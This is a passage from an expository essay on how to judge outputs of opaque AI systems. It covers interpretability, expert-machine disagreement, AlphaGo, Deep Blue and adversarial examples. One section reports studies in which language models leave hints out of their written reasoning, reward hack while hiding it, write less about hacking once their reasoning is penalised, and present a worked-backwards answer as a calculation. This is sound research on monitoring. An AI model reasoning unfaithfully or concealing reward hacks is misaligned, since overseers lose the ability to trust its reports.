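An error may also involve many neurons rather than one. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. The number involved also grows with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they studied in one model, and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the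 same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons because it has so many more in total. An explanation may therefore be too long for a person to follow even if each part is readable.

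### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this reasoning is much easier than tracing a circuit, and it often reveals a mistake immediately. But it is useful evidence of what caused an answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what actually influenced the answer, which Claude's account of its addition did not.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the faithfulness of models' stated reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on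 average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation did not show that it was complete.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. They exploited the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

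The models in those experiments are now old, but newer evidence suggests that training can make reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. During the run, the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

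If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. An engineer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when the number of unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run, the training process had no access to the reasoning, and the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in suspicious words. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

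This result can occur even when engineers do not penalise reasoning directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports training open models with and without a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. Models trained with the term still learned to hack, but they wrote as though they were really solving the problem. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when instructed to. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

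A model's written reasoning is therefore more informative about what it mentions than about what it omits. If a model writes that it chose A because a professor recommended it, an engineer has a good lead. But the recommendation may still have decided the answer even when the reasoning doesn't mention the professor.

Circuit tracing can sometimes show how a model reached an answer when its written steps do not. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to calculate 5 times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5, and confirmed their answer. The trace showed that Claude had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get the 0.8 it needed, although its written steps look like a calculation. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

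### Learning from a surprising success

These cases all start from errors or suspicious behaviour, but the same tools could in principle explain why a machine succeeded where experts would have failed. The clearest attempt so far concerns AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. This is harder than checking whether it uses familiar ideas, because nobody can supply labelled examples of an unknown idea. AlphaZero has a network that evaluates positions and a search that looks ahead through possible moves. The researchers used both to try to find ideas that would explain a whole plan, not just a single position.

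Inside the network, each position is a long list of numbers. The researchers represented a concept as a direction $v$ in the space of such lists, so that a position can score high or low on it. For each concept, they solved

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that the concept constraints hold.}$$

The constraints require positions on the path AlphaZero selected to score higher on $v$ than positions on paths it rejected. Many directions might meet these constraints. The quantity $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Keeping it small favours a direction with few nonzero entries, which makes the concept simpler.

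Most directions found this way may not be interesting, so the researchers filtered them twice. They kept a concept only if another AI program that did not already know it could learn it from examples and then choose better moves. They also compared the internal representations of AlphaZero's games with those of human games, and kept concepts that contained information found only in AlphaZero's. Finally, they made puzzles from positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

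In one puzzle, most players playing White would capture with a rook on the right side of the board, where they already have an attack. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first row to regroup on the left. According to Schut and colleagues, this was the only plan that kept White's advantage. Someone who didn't know the plan might think the queen move wasted a turn.

Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve chess puzzles based on concepts from AlphaZero. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried more puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions and, judging by their comments, understood and appreciated its plans. The researchers suspect that human players have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely.

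Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this sort of puzzle. The method also finds only concepts that a single direction can represent. It did not put the concepts into words, so the grandmasters had to work them out from examples, which they could do because they already knew so much chess. Even so, they had begun to learn something they could apply themselves from an opaque system, unlike the radiologist whose classifier gives no reasons.

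Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check who is right in chess than in science or medicine. Their puzzles measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is a sensible measure only because AlphaZero's results had already established its strength. The extracted concept explains why AlphaZero moved the queen, but whether the move was good depends on what happens on the board.

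The same is true of every tool for looking inside a system. The trace of the Dallas question shows that Claude reached "Austin" through Texas, but someone has to check a map to confirm that Dallas is in Texas. A trace is better at exposing a bad reason, which is grounds for rechecking the answer, but the answer may still be correct. For example, if the researchers had told Claude that they got 3 for the cosine problem, it could have worked backwards to a cosine of 0.6 and confirmed the correct answer.

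## Why can a correct new answer look like a mistake?

A mathematician who believes that 8,051 is prime will probably dismiss a program that outputs "not prime". If the program also outputs "83 × 97", the mathematician has something to check besides the answer itself. They can multiply the two numbers and change their mind within a minute, even if they thought little of the program.

Most outputs of opaque systems come with nothing that is easy to check. A reviewer can usually judge an answer only by how well it fits what they already believe and how often the system has been right before. A novel correct output by definition fits those beliefs badly, so it looks wrong for the same reason a real error does.

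Judging an answer by how well it fits what experts already believe is often sensible. Experts know a lot, and when a source is less reliable than they are, most of its answers that contradict them are wrong. But this habit also leads reviewers to reject discoveries, and it works less well as machines improve.

### Who is right when an expert and a machine disagree?

In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) imagine an oncologist and a medical AI that disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 past cases, and the AI in 990. Both were right in most of those cases, which makes their records look nearly equal, but they cannot both be right when they disagree.

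Suppose an expert and a machine with these records answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The expert gets 50 questions wrong, and the machine is right on 99% of those, or 49.5. The machine gets 10 wrong, and the expert is right on 95% of those, or 9.5. (The halves are averages over many such sets of questions.) They disagree on 59 questions, and the machine is right on 49.5 of them, which is 84%. In general, if the machine's accuracy is $m$ and the expert's is $e$,

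$$P(\text{machine right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{m(1-e)}{m(1-e) + e(1-m)}.$$

If evaluators use the expert's verdicts as the answer key, the machine gets credit for the 940.5 questions that both answered correctly and the 0.5 that both got wrong. It therefore scores 94.1% instead of 99%, and even a perfect machine would score only 95%. Of the machine's 59 recorded errors, 49.5 are false rejections.

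The result is very different for a machine that is right on only 800 questions:

| | Machine right on 990 | Machine right on 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 940.5 | 760 |
| Only the machine right | 49.5 | 40 |
| Only the expert right | 9.5 | 190 |
| Both wrong | 0.5 | 10 |
| Machine's share of correct answers when they disagree | 84% | 17% |
| Machine's score with the expert as the key | 94.1% | 77.0% |

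A reviewer who always sides with the expert is right in 83% of disagreements with the weaker machine but only 16% of disagreements with the stronger one. Siding with the expert stops being the better choice once the machine is as accurate as the expert. A reviewer who learned the habit on weak machines may not notice this change, because scoring a machine against the expert's answer key cannot show that the machine has become more accurate than the expert.

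### What if the assumptions are wrong?

In practice, experts and machines often make related mistakes, because a blurred scan is hard for everyone and many machines learn from labels that experts supplied. Suppose the stronger machine and the expert share 5 mistakes instead of 0.5. They then disagree on only 50 questions, and the machine is right on 45 of them, or 90%. Its score against the expert's key rises to 95%, partly because five of its wrong answers match the key. If the weaker machine shares 30 mistakes with the expert instead of 10, it is right in only 11% of disagreements, yet its score rises to 81%, slightly above its true accuracy. Shared errors raise the machine's score and make it more likely that the more accurate side is right when the two disagree. They also make agreement less reassuring, because more wrong answers go unquestioned.

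Experts also make some of the same mistakes. If a second expert were also right on 950 questions but made unrelated mistakes, the two experts would agree 90.5% of the time. The stronger machine agrees with the first expert 94.1% of the time, which would suggest it is better than either of them. But if the experts learned from the same textbooks and share 30 of their 50 mistakes, they agree 96% of the time, and the machine looks like the outlier.

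When a question has more than two possible answers, the expert and the machine can both be wrong in different ways. This hardly matters for the expert and the stronger machine, whose 84% falls by less than one percentage point. It matters more on hard questions. Take an expert who is right on 600 and a machine that is right on 700. With two possible answers, the machine is right in 61% of disagreements. If there are so many possible answers that the two never make the same mistake, the machine is right in 48% of disagreements, the expert in 31%, and neither in 21%. The machine's score against the expert's key also falls, from 54% to 42%. (Some questions have several correct answers, and then both sides may be right when they disagree. Two different chess moves may each win the game, although the key lists only one.)

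The 84% is also an average over all disagreements, many of which may be routine cases in which the expert overlooked something, so it may not apply to startling outputs. Suppose that, among the disagreements, reviewers find 10% of the machine's correct answers startling and 60% of its wrong ones. Then about 5 correct answers and about 6 wrong ones are startling, and the machine is right in only 46% of the startling cases. With these accuracies, that percentage falls below half once wrong answers are more than 5.2 times as likely as correct ones to be startling.

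A surprising answer is some evidence of error if the machine's mistakes tend to look odd. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object to relying on error counts alone partly because a machine's errors can be so strange. But if a machine errs mostly by repeating popular misconceptions, its wrong answers look familiar, so a surprising answer from it is more likely than average to be correct.

All of these calculations use each side's true accuracy, which reviewers seldom know. In games, reviewers can estimate a player's strength from results instead of experts' opinions.

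### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, the Google DeepMind program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board.

In a game it went on to win, AlphaGo played what one commentator called "a very strange move" and another said he had thought was a mistake, according to *How Google's AI Viewed the Move No Human Could Understand* (2016). Google Arts & Culture describes a commentator double-checking his screens in case something had gone wrong. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo a few months earlier, said he had never seen a person play such a move, and came to think it beautiful.

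AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play each move, and it rated move 37 as unlikely. Its search favoured likelier moves at first, so Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value for the program to choose it. AlphaGo estimated separately how usual a move was and how good it was, but the commentators could see only that the move was unusual and had to guess from that whether it was good.

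Winning the game did not prove that AlphaGo's move 37 was good. An AlphaGo researcher told the University of Toronto that it is generally quite hard to tell which moves in Go are decisive. One contributor to the forum discussion *what was so great about move 37* complains that people credited AlphaGo with intuition only because it had won, without defining the word. AlphaGo's 4–1 match victory is better evidence because it shows that the program generally chose good moves, though even a strong player makes some bad ones.

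The fifth game shows how uncertain such judgments can be. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) mentions an early move by AlphaGo that might have been either a mistake or an inventive idea. Lee resigned after 280 moves, but AlphaGo could have won in either case.

In the fourth game, the only one AlphaGo lost, Lee played a move that the program's model of human play had given about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played. According to the same researcher, the consensus was that this move was a turning point in the game.

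### Playing against a perfect database

Go is too complicated for anyone to know the best move in most positions, but some chess endings are simple enough for a computer to solve completely. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) explains how Ken Thompson of Bell Labs solved the ending in which White has a king and queen and Black has a king and rook. His program listed all 1.9 million positions and marked those in which Black was in checkmate. It then worked backwards to the positions from which White could give checkmate in one move, then to those in which every Black move led to one of these, and so on. The resulting database showed how many moves White needed to win from every winning position. With perfect play on both sides, the longest win took 31 moves.

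Strong players told Thompson and Friedel that this ending was "quite easy" to win, then repeatedly failed to beat the database. The best-documented attempts are by Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion. *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) dates them to 1977 and analyses them in detail. Browne had the queen and started from one of the hardest positions, 31 moves from a win. He had 50 moves and two hours to win.

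Because the database gives the distance to a win, anyone can calculate what each of Browne's moves cost him. If $D$ is the number of moves White still needs, and Black defends perfectly, then

$$\text{cost of a move} = D_{\text{after}} - (D_{\text{before}} - 1).$$

If White is 20 moves from winning, a perfect move leaves 19. A move that leaves 22 makes the win three moves longer than necessary, even though White is still winning and may see nothing wrong with it.

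In the first game Browne made 12 such mistakes in 45 moves, which added 23 moves to the 31 he needed to win. The total of 54 was over the limit of 50, so he stopped. He prepared intensively for a week and tried again from a rotated version of almost the same position. This time his 12 mistakes added 19 moves, and he won on move 50. Jansen suspects that Browne was slightly lucky, since the two games had gone much the same way until about move 31.

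The database's choices were hard to follow because players rely on rules of thumb, and Jansen found that some common ones help only at certain distances from the win. For example, moving the rook away from its king usually loses the rook quickly, but the most stubborn defences often require it. A reviewer who applied the rule of keeping the two together would mark some perfect moves as blunders.

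Thompson's method was no secret and each step was simple, but Jansen found that for many positions the only way to explain the database's figure seemed to be to set out a large part of the tree of possible moves. The database is therefore opaque in Beisbart's sense, yet its results are correct. People can still learn from it. Friedel recalls that Peter Leko, then 14, failed in his first attempt to win with the queen, worked out a strategy in bed that night, and played flawlessly at breakfast.

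Databases have also corrected the textbooks. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position with two bishops against a knight that they judged to be a draw. The endgame magazine EG reported that Thompson's computer had shown that this position and nearly every other in that ending were wins, although winning could take 66 moves. An examiner using the old textbook as an answer key would have marked the computer wrong. But a sceptic could test the computer's answer by playing the knight's side and trying to hold the draw.

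### A bad move that looked deep

When a machine gives no reasons for its output, a mistake can also look brilliant. In 1997, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, was winning the first game of a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Near the end, the computer made a baffling move that hastened its defeat. In *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explains that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but a bug made it switch at the last second to a random one. Campbell heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move.

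The writer Nate Silver, whom Boyd of the University of Houston quotes, has argued that Kasparov's confidence was damaged because he took the move as a sign of "superior intelligence". If so, this was a false acceptance. But Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. The evidence for the bug is stronger than the evidence for its effect on Kasparov, because Campbell helped to build the machine but had only a theory about Kasparov's state of mind.

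Some retellings also confuse the random move with a good one from the second game. In *Wired* in 2012, Finley attributed a move that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had called "incredibly refined" to the bug. That description fits a bishop move in game two, which *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) explains without any bug. Deep Blue had been about to win material with its queen, but a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return. It therefore spent about 15 minutes on the decision instead of the usual three and chose a bishop move that kept the gains without this drawback. Kasparov could not believe that a machine had found the move and suggested that people might have helped it.

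Later in the same game, Deep Blue made a real mistake that allowed Kasparov to force a draw by checking its king endlessly. Kasparov did not see this and resigned. Greengard, Kasparov's own aide, says Kasparov assumed the computer would never allow such a draw, but might have tried for it against a person. His account makes the case for a false acceptance much stronger here.

Kasparov couldn't understand how a machine that had found the bishop move could miss what he called an easy draw. Chess programmers saw no contradiction, because Deep Blue could search far enough ahead to reach the consequences of the bishop move but not quite far enough to reach the draw. Deep Blue was not opaque to its engineers in the way a neural network is, but Kasparov had no access to their explanation during the game. He had to judge its moves by his idea of how computers play, and after the bishop move he probably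 overestimated what the machine could do.

### Why games settle disputes cheaply

Kasparov's supporters found the missed draw, and his team told him at lunch the next day. Anyone with a chessboard could set up the position and try the moves, so finding the draw didn't require access to Deep Blue.

A game has rules that both sides accept, and its result does not depend on whether experts approve of how the winner played. Players can also return to the same position and try another move. Suppose that a strange move raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. One game would provide almost no evidence of the difference, but about 1,600 games with the strange move and 1,600 with the ordinary one would probably be enough to detect it by the usual statistical standards. Computers can easily play those games against each other, and a bad move harms nobody. Even these games would not prove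 that the move is best, since stronger opponents might find a reply that the computers missed. Only a complete solution can prove that, and Thompson thought that solving all of chess was beyond the resources of the universe.

Few other fields have these advantages. If a classifier reports cancer on a scan that a radiologist has called clear, doctors cannot both treat and not treat the same patient to compare the results. A slow-growing tumour may take years to become apparent, and if surgeons remove it, nobody learns whether it would have done harm. A panel of radiologists asked to decide whether the classifier was right may also share the belief that its output contradicts.

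## Is a pattern that no human can see a discovery or an artefact?

The commentators who doubted AlphaGo's move 37 could see the move, but a network may also respond to something in its input that nobody can see. Its answer may then reflect a real pattern that people have missed or an artefact of the network or the camera, and people cannot tell which by looking at the input again.

Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change a network's answer. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a famous one in 2014. Their network recognised a panda in a photograph, but after they changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, it answered "gibbon" with 99% confidence. Researchers tended to treat such answers as aberrations caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the vast number of possible images. *Adversarial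 Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that networks give these answers because they rely on patterns that really help to predict what a photograph shows.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, including birds, cats and frogs. Their main experiment went as follows:

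1. They trained a network on the photographs with the correct labels.
2. They picked a wrong label for each training photograph by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every bird.
3. They altered each photograph slightly to make the network give the wrong label. If $x$ is the original and $t$ the wrong label, they looked for the image $x'$ within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that minimised the network's loss $L(x', t)$, a measure of how far its output was from $t$.
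4. They gave the altered photograph the label $t$. To a person it still showed a bird, but its label was now "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these photographs alone, and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified 43.7% of the normal photographs correctly. Guessing would have scored 10%, and a network trained in the usual way scored 95.3%. If the new network had relied on beaks and wings, it would have learned to call birds cats and scored close to zero. It must have learned from the alterations, so the change that made the first network label a bird "cat" must have contained something that also occurs in normal photographs of cats.

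When the researchers picked the new labels at random, accuracy rose to 63.3%. On a second collection, drawn from the larger ImageNet database, accuracy was 64.4% with the fixed rule and 87.9% with random labels.

To explain the result, they distinguished two properties of a feature, which here means any quantity that a program can calculate from an image. Let $y$ be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let $f(x)$ be the value of the feature in image $x$. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted alteration $\delta$:

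$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

Suppose that ear shape and a faint texture each have the value 1 in cats and −1 in dogs. Both features then identify the animal equally well in normal photographs. Suppose also that an alteration too small for anyone to notice can change the ear value by at most 0.1 but the texture value by 2. A cat's ear value stays at 0.9 or above, while its texture value can fall to −1, the value for a dog. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour ear shape over texture.

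This would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the relabelled photographs. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these photographs, as one would expect if the networks were picking up the same faint features.

Ilyas and colleagues point out that if a network relies on features that mean nothing to people, no explanation of its answers can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to a person. One remedy is to train networks to ignore such features. The researchers built a set of photographs that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist alterations. Networks trained on this set were harder to fool, but they were less accurate on normal photographs.

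### Replies and later tests

The online journal *Distill* published several replies, most of which confirmed the experimental result but disputed its meaning. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of visible features. With random labels, such traces explained at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that this can happen and said they had included the fixed rule for that reason. Under that rule, visible features point to the wrong label, so traces of them cannot account for the 43.7%.

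Eric Wallace objected that the new network was really learning from the old one, which had been trained on correct labels and passed on what it had learned through the alterations. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this description but denied that it was an objection, since the first network could pass on useful features only if the alterations contained some. They seem right about that, but their own illustration shows that a useful feature may also be a shortcut. A network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such labels would learn the same association and would label many real frogs correctly.

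Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful at all. He trained ten further networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ from different starting weights, and looked for alterations that would fool the original network $f$ but leave the others correct. He did this by minimising

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

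where $t$ is the wrong label and $y$ the correct one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with alterations of this kind and of the standard kind:

| | Standard alterations | Nakkiran's alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the original network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Led a newly trained network to the same wrong answer | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| After training on the altered photographs: correct on normal photographs | 33.2% | 2.8% |
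| After training on the altered photographs: gave the wrong label that the rule assigns | 27.3% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's alterations, the new network could learn only from the visible contents of the images. It learned to call birds cats, as a person taught with the same examples would have.

The new network learned both sorts of feature from the standard alterations, in proportions that depended on the method. The figures in the table come from alterations with a limit on their total size. When Nakkiran limited the change to each pixel instead, the new network was right on only 23.7% of normal photographs and followed the visible features on 40.4%. The hidden features were therefore real enough to learn from, but they did not always influence the network more than the visible ones did.

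Nakkiran also built a case in which the data contained no fragile patterns. The task was to distinguish all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A simple rule solves this task and tolerates large alterations. After a single pass through the training data, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was robust. After it had been trained to match 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a tiny alteration changed its answer on almost every test image. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed both results and said they had never meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature.

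A more recent explanation places much of the cause inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. The features then have to overlap, so that activating one slightly activates others. If feature $i$ overlaps with a target feature by $\epsilon_i$, and an attacker raises it by $\delta_i$, the target rises by

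$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Raising one feature by 0.1 when its overlap with the target is 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the target. Doing the same to 50 features adds 0.5, which may be enough to change the answer.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool with altered inputs, and training them to resist such alterations reduced the superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, and only by an indirect measure. The result agreed with their account, but they say they cannot yet tell how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of real networks. To the extent that they are right, a network that labels an altered photograph of a bird "cat" is partly responding to interference among its own features, although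 each of those features may reliably indicate something in normal photographs.

### Real patterns, noise and artefacts

A pattern can predict labels well without belonging to the things in the photographs. The philosopher Cameron Buckner develops this point in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He accepts that the hidden features are useful for prediction, but thinks that the debate about whether they are real patterns or noise has left out a third possibility, that they are artefacts. In lens flare, for example, sunlight scatters inside a camera and produces bright spots in the photograph that were not in the scene. These spots can be mistaken for objects, but someone who understands lenses can use them to work out where the sun was.

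Mathematics has a similar case, the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1, the sum of the first $N$ waves is

$$S_N(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}.$$

Near the jump, the sum of waves rises to about 1.18, although the signal never exceeds 1. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump but never removes it. The peak reliably indicates where the jump is but overstates the signal's height, so whether to use an artefact depends on the purpose.

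On the other hand, a pattern may be real even though people cannot see it. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, where most people have three, and their plumage can contain contrasts that are obvious to other birds and invisible to us. (Nor are people always blind to what a network has picked up. In one experiment that Buckner describes, people tried to guess which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did much better than chance on most of them.)

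A good record of predictions cannot by itself show which kind of pattern a network has found. Buckner compares the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", which means green before some date or blue after it. If the date is in the future, every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". W. V. Quine replied that people have some reason to trust categories such as green, because evolution shaped human senses to notice features worth tracking. A network's hidden features have no such history. But Quine also expected sciences to stop relying on everyday ideas of similarity as they matured, so he might well have accepted a feature that no one can see if it proved productive enough.

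To tell a discovery from an artefact, researchers need evidence about where the pattern comes from. A classifier might, for example, use a faint texture to detect cancer. Buckner suggests triangulation, in which researchers apply several different methods to the same data and put more trust in patterns that all of them find. If networks of very different designs respond to the texture, it is less likely to be a product of one design. Ilyas and colleagues found roughly this kind of agreement across five designs. But every network could also find a texture that the scanner adds to its images, so the hospital should scan the same patients on another make of machine too. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on photographs from the same collection as the training images, and networks that rely on shortcuts can also pass that test.

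Researchers can also try to find out how an artefact would arise. Early image-generating networks left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these to the step that enlarges the image, predicted when they would appear, and reduced them by changing that step. A texture that a cancer classifier relies on would probably be an artefact if it disappeared after a similar change, and a discovery if pathologists found that tumours of one type have a structure that would produce it.

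Buckner also wants a catalogue of the kinds of hidden feature and the conditions that produce each. Another of Goh's replies, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), made a start by describing two kinds. One combines many weak features into a useful one, and may be worth keeping. The other mixes a good visible feature with a fragile, useless one, and a network would lose nothing by using the visible feature alone.

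### Strange error

Until researchers have such a catalogue, hidden patterns will cause strange errors that nobody can anticipate. Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a strange error as one whose cause people would miss or think irrelevant, and which would seem radically wrong to people who knew the truth.

Some adversarial examples cause strange errors, but not all of them lead to absurd answers. Strange errors also occur without an attacker, and researchers have collected ordinary, unaltered photographs that a standard network labels absurdly. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think strange errors are most likely where there are many possible answers. It is unclear whether a wrong answer to "cancer or clear?" can be absurd, but a program that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases might diagnose meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour.

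They attribute the network's absurd errors to a difference in how people and networks group things. A person who misidentifies an elephant will probably say something close, such as "hippopotamus". A network may group the possible answers quite differently, so its second-best answer can be one that no person would consider.

Their example of what this means for trust comes from a 2020 talk by Humphreys, who died before publishing the argument. A man called Roger identifies cubes in photographs and is almost always right, but when he gets a cube wrong, he calls it something like a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought that such a blunder should reduce our confidence that Roger's other beliefs about cubes are well justified.

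Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that how far an answer is justified depends on the kind and size of the errors as well as their number. People seldom notice this when they judge a human expert such as a doctor. They make similar mistakes themselves, so they already know roughly what the doctor's are like and need only the count. They have no such background knowledge about a network.

If Roger is right 99% of the time, each of his answers is 99% likely to be right, however odd his errors are, as long as the photographs stay much the same. But his answer "hippopotamus" suggests that he is not recognising cubes in the way everyone assumed, which gives people less reason to expect 99% on different kinds of photographs. The kind of error also affects the harm. Confusing two tumours that need the same treatment may make no difference to the patient, but confusing a tumour with an infection could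 be fatal.

Strange errors can be hard to spot. Anyone can see that it is wrong to label a panda as a gibbon, but doctors who do not yet know about the tumour may find a diagnosis of meningitis plausible. A novel correct output can arise in the same way as a strange error, when a detail that people overlook leads to an answer they would not have given.

### A limit on strangeness

Humphreys suggested that scientists should count a model as reliable only if its strangeness has a limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider turning this into a rule about which medical systems hospitals may use. Experts would judge how similar the possible answers are to one another, and researchers would turn these judgments into a measure of distance, $d$. If $g(X)$ is the model's answer to input $X$ and $a(X)$ is the accurate one, the model is admissible only if

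$$d\big(g(X), a(X)\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for every possible input } X,$$

where $\delta$ is a threshold set by convention.

The first difficulty they raise is that no finite test can establish this. Suppose that a model makes no strange errors on 10,000 test scans. By the usual statistical standard, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, so a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year could see 30 strange errors a year. Even this estimate assumes that future scans resemble the test scans. Engineers can say only that they have not yet seen an error beyond the limit, and they can more or less say that already.

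Mathematical proof partly addresses this problem. Some methods can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter a network's answer to a particular image. But the guarantee covers only images very close to that one, and the answer may still be wrong.

The rule would also exclude accurate models. Suppose that one model makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, one of them strange, while another makes 50 errors, all ordinary. The rule allows only the second, yet the first does less harm unless its strange error is at least 41 times as harmful as an ordinary one. A strange error might be that harmful in some areas of medicine. A limit on the rate of strange errors, weighted by the harm they do, would therefore be easier to defend than an absolute ban, and it could also be tested.

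A correct answer is at distance zero from the truth, so in principle the rule would never exclude a model for making a discovery. In practice, evaluators would have to measure the distance from a reference answer supplied by experts. If the experts were wrong, a model could be excluded for answering correctly.

### Filtering out unusual outputs

Engineers can measure how far an output lies from the training data even when nobody knows the truth. Rathkopf discusses a filter that uses such a measure, which Aithal and colleagues proposed in 2025 for diffusion models. These models generate an image or other output by starting from random noise and removing it in steps.

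Real data often form separate clusters. Photographs of hands, for example, show certain arrangements of fingers and nothing in between. A diffusion model learns a smoothed version of the data, so it sometimes produces outputs in the gaps, such as a hand with six fingers. Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as an output $x$ for which $q(x) \le \epsilon$, where $q$ is the probability density of the real data and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. Their filter compares the model's successive predictions of the finished result as it removes the noise, and discards the output if these predictions vary unusually widely. In their tests, the filter removed 95% of the hallucinations and kept the vast majority of normal outputs.

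There is a good case for filters like this, because they can check millions of outputs automatically, without an expert to judge each one. And if the aim is to produce more examples of a familiar kind, an output unlike any of the real examples is usually a mistake.

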